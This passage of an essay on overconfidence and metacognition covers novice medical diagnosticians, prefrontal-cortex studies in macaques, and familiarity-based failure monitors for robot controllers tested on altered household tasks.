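In the zombie task, accuracy at least rose along with confidence. Hong, Son and Kim (2026) studied real illnesses in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*. In their first experiment, 86 American undergraduates diagnosed imaginary patients with diseases such as measles, mumps and meningitis. At each of three stages, the students saw a new symptom, chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence. One group had no medical information, another studied a list of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the list throughout. They expected the group that studied for five minutes to be the most overconfident.

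The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* reports that brief study made people more confident but less accurate than they would have been with no information. The students may have half-remembered a list and considered rare diseases when they would otherwise have relied on everyday knowledge, though this is a guess. The comparison with the third group is less informative because those students could look up the answers while they worked. The researchers also chose cases that only 40% to 60% of people in a pilot study got right, and most people overestimate themselves somewhat on tasks that hard.

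Learning more about a case can have a similar effect on trained people. Hong and colleagues describe an older study by Oskamp in which clinicians learned about one patient in stages. Their confidence in the diagnosis rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

If confidence grows faster than skill early in learning, the most overconfident people in a population should be those with some knowledge, not those with the least. Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* reports that a team led by the social scientist Joana Gonçalves de Sá analysed four large surveys of scientific knowledge, covering the United States and Europe over 30 years, and found that people with a fair amount of knowledge were the most overconfident. Sanchez and Dunning likewise found that self-ratings of financial literacy jump among young adults, while actual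 knowledge rises slowly throughout adulthood. These surveys compare different people, so they cannot show that anyone's confidence changed this way over a lifetime.

In medicine, the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest among students. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* asked medical students, residents and certified specialists to diagnose skin conditions from images. The students were right least often, but their confidence was not reliably lower than the residents'. This fits a surge in confidence after a little learning. Because the study had no participants without medical training, it would also fit Kruger and Dunning's original claim that people with little skill overestimate their ability.

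These results are all averages, so they don't show whether beginners' confidence is on the wrong scale or fails to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The mechanism suggests some of both. A person who trusts a false rule will be surest where the rule applies most clearly, and those may well be the cases she gets wrong.

### What monkeys know about things they have never seen

A person facing a new task must judge what she does not know as well as what she does. Experiments on macaques suggest that the brain handles these judgments partly in different places. In work published in 2018 and shortly before, Miyamoto and colleagues used a drug to temporarily silence small parts of the frontal cortex. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* summarises their finding that one area supported the monkeys' judgments of their memory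 for items seen some time ago, while another supported their judgments about more recent items. A third area, the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain, supported their awareness that they had never seen an item.

Subias and colleagues also report that silencing these areas left the monkeys' performance on the memory tests intact. With the frontopolar cortex silenced, a monkey could still recognise which pictures were new but was worse at judging how far to trust its answer. If monkeys judged everything on one scale from familiar to unfamiliar, with new pictures at the bottom, silencing one area should have disturbed judgments about faint memories and new pictures together. It did not, which suggests that recognising one's own ignorance is a separate task. However, a new picture may simply provide less evidence than an old one, and the frontopolar cortex may matter whenever evidence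 is scarce.

People also need to judge a new task before they try it. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* examined a neighbouring region, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, people judged upcoming decisions differently and chose to take on some that they then failed. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* reports that macaques can make such advance judgments too, using two areas whose combined connections resemble those of the human region.

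Macaques do reasonably well when only the stimuli are new. Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from perceptual tasks to a memory task, and Subias and colleagues cite several other studies in which macaques kept using the opt-out sensibly with new tasks or pictures. If the monkeys had treated unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, they would have declined all the new pictures. Capuchins transfer the opt-out much less.

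These tests were easier than a truly new task, because the buttons, the payoffs and the testing routine stayed the same. They also mostly test whether an animal can rank trials by difficulty. A macaque that had become overconfident would skip too few trials, but it could still pass if the ones it skipped were the hard ones. Even the ability to rank trials has limits in how well it transfers. Subias and colleagues describe evidence that monkeys' confidence is more consistent within memory tasks, or within perceptual tasks, than between the two.

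### Robots under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf, their familiarity-based monitor, on altered versions of the LIBERO household tasks. The robot's π0.5 controller succeeded on about 91% of ordinary runs and 96% of runs with changed lighting. Its success rate fell to 16% when the camera was moved, 15% when the arm started in a different position, and 4% on previously unseen tasks.

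Before each test, the researchers refitted the two Platt scaling parameters on labelled runs from the same altered suite. Refitting corrects a wrong scale, so their results show only whether the ranking was preserved. The table gives Brier scores for π0.5 (lower is better). The constant-guess column is calculated from the success rate.

| What changed | Success rate | Same guess for every run | Monitor before the first movement | Monitor halfway through |
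|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.038 |
| Positions | 82% | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.024 |
| Layout | 80% | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.029 |
| "Semantic" changes | 97% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| The task itself | 4% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

Before the first movement, the monitor did no better than a constant guess. After refitting, its predictions reflected the average success rate for each suite but gave little information about individual runs. The same was true on the ordinary tasks, so the changes did not cause this.

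Halfway through, the monitor was much better than a constant guess in four of the five rows, so it kept some ability to rank runs with new objects and layouts. It is hard to say how much, because part of the improvement may again come from failed runs being longer.

The exception is the suite with semantic changes. There, the monitor's Brier score and ECE were both 0.034, which is also the proportion of runs that failed. Negative log-likelihood takes the logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. The monitor scored 0.94 on this measure, whereas a constant guess would have scored about 0.15. All three figures are what one would expect if the monitor gave practically every run a 100% chance of success, including the failures. Huang and colleagues also report confident errors under changed lighting, and suggest that a small number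 of them dominate the score.

Refitting may have caused this. The researchers used 50 labelled runs for the ordinary suites. If they used about as many here, a set with a 3.4% failure rate would contain one or two failures, and about one such set in six would contain none. A curve fitted to almost no failures can easily put every later run near 100%. Refitting was easier for the engineer in the new kitchen because half of her runs failed. When failures are rare, a few labelled trials may not be enough to correct even the scale.

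Without refitting, a familiarity score could also produce estimates of success that are far too low. Suppose the monitor converts an unfamiliarity score *u* into a chance of success using 1/(1 + e^(4*u* − 4)). An ordinary run with a *u* of 0.4 gets 92%. If new lighting makes every scene look less familiar and raises every score by 0.8, the same run gets 31%, though the robot may be as capable as before. Refitting the formula on a few newly labelled runs would fix this, because the order of the runs has not changed.

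A ranking can also fail to carry over, as it did when Orgad and colleagues' error classifiers were applied to new question sets. Rescaling could not have fixed Izawa and colleagues' add-on either, because the add-on made every 8-bit model answer "16-bit" when the compression method was new.

### Does familiarity stand in for competence?

People and machines may judge whether they can do a task by how familiar it seems, which could explain much of these failures. Familiarity can grow faster than skill, and it can come from the wrong features of a task.

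Some robot monitors treat unfamiliar states as a sign of failure. VLAConf's score does this, as do monitors based on action probabilities, which Zollo and Zemel expect to be high in familiar states. The assumption is sensible for a robot that learned by copying successful runs. For example, a closed gripper far from the cup is rare in recordings of those runs and suggests that the attempt is failing.

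Familiar words can mislead people in the same way, as the feeling-of-knowing studies showed. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* describes a case similar to that of the novice diagnosticians. According to Atir, one of the researchers, students who have taken an introductory course assume they understand anything that sounds related to it. The course also gives them just enough of a framework to guess at terms it never covered, and they often guess wrong.

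But unfamiliarity predicts failure only when the unfamiliar part matters to the task. The change of lighting made the scene new without making the robot perform much worse. Huang and colleagues warn that a monitor can easily misclassify a new scene or instruction as a sign of trouble. It is more dangerous to miss a likely failure because everything looks familiar, as it would to an analyst making long-term forecasts about a country she knows well, or to a robot whose gripper motor had weakened overnight.

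The familiarity explanation also only partly fits the beginners. It accounts for their caution at the start, when everything about the disease is new. But Sanchez and Dunning attribute the later surge in confidence to the beginners' theories, which are distinct from familiarity. An experimenter could separate the two by showing some beginners a series of patients without diagnoses. If familiarity drives confidence, theirs should still rise. If theories drive it, their confidence should stay near 50%, because they would have no diagnoses from which to build a rule. And if the frontopolar cortex plays a special role in recognising what is new, macaques probably do more than register low familiarity.

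A monitor needs examples of failure to tell harmless novelty from harmful novelty. VLAConf's familiarity network learned only from successes, so it could measure how far a run differed from them but not whether that kind of difference mattered. Huang and colleagues describe another detector, SAFE, that learned from labelled successes and failures on many tasks. This training requires varied failed runs, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. Human beginners can get experience of failure more easily. In the zombie studies, their confidence stopped climbing for a time once further cases had contradicted their early theories.
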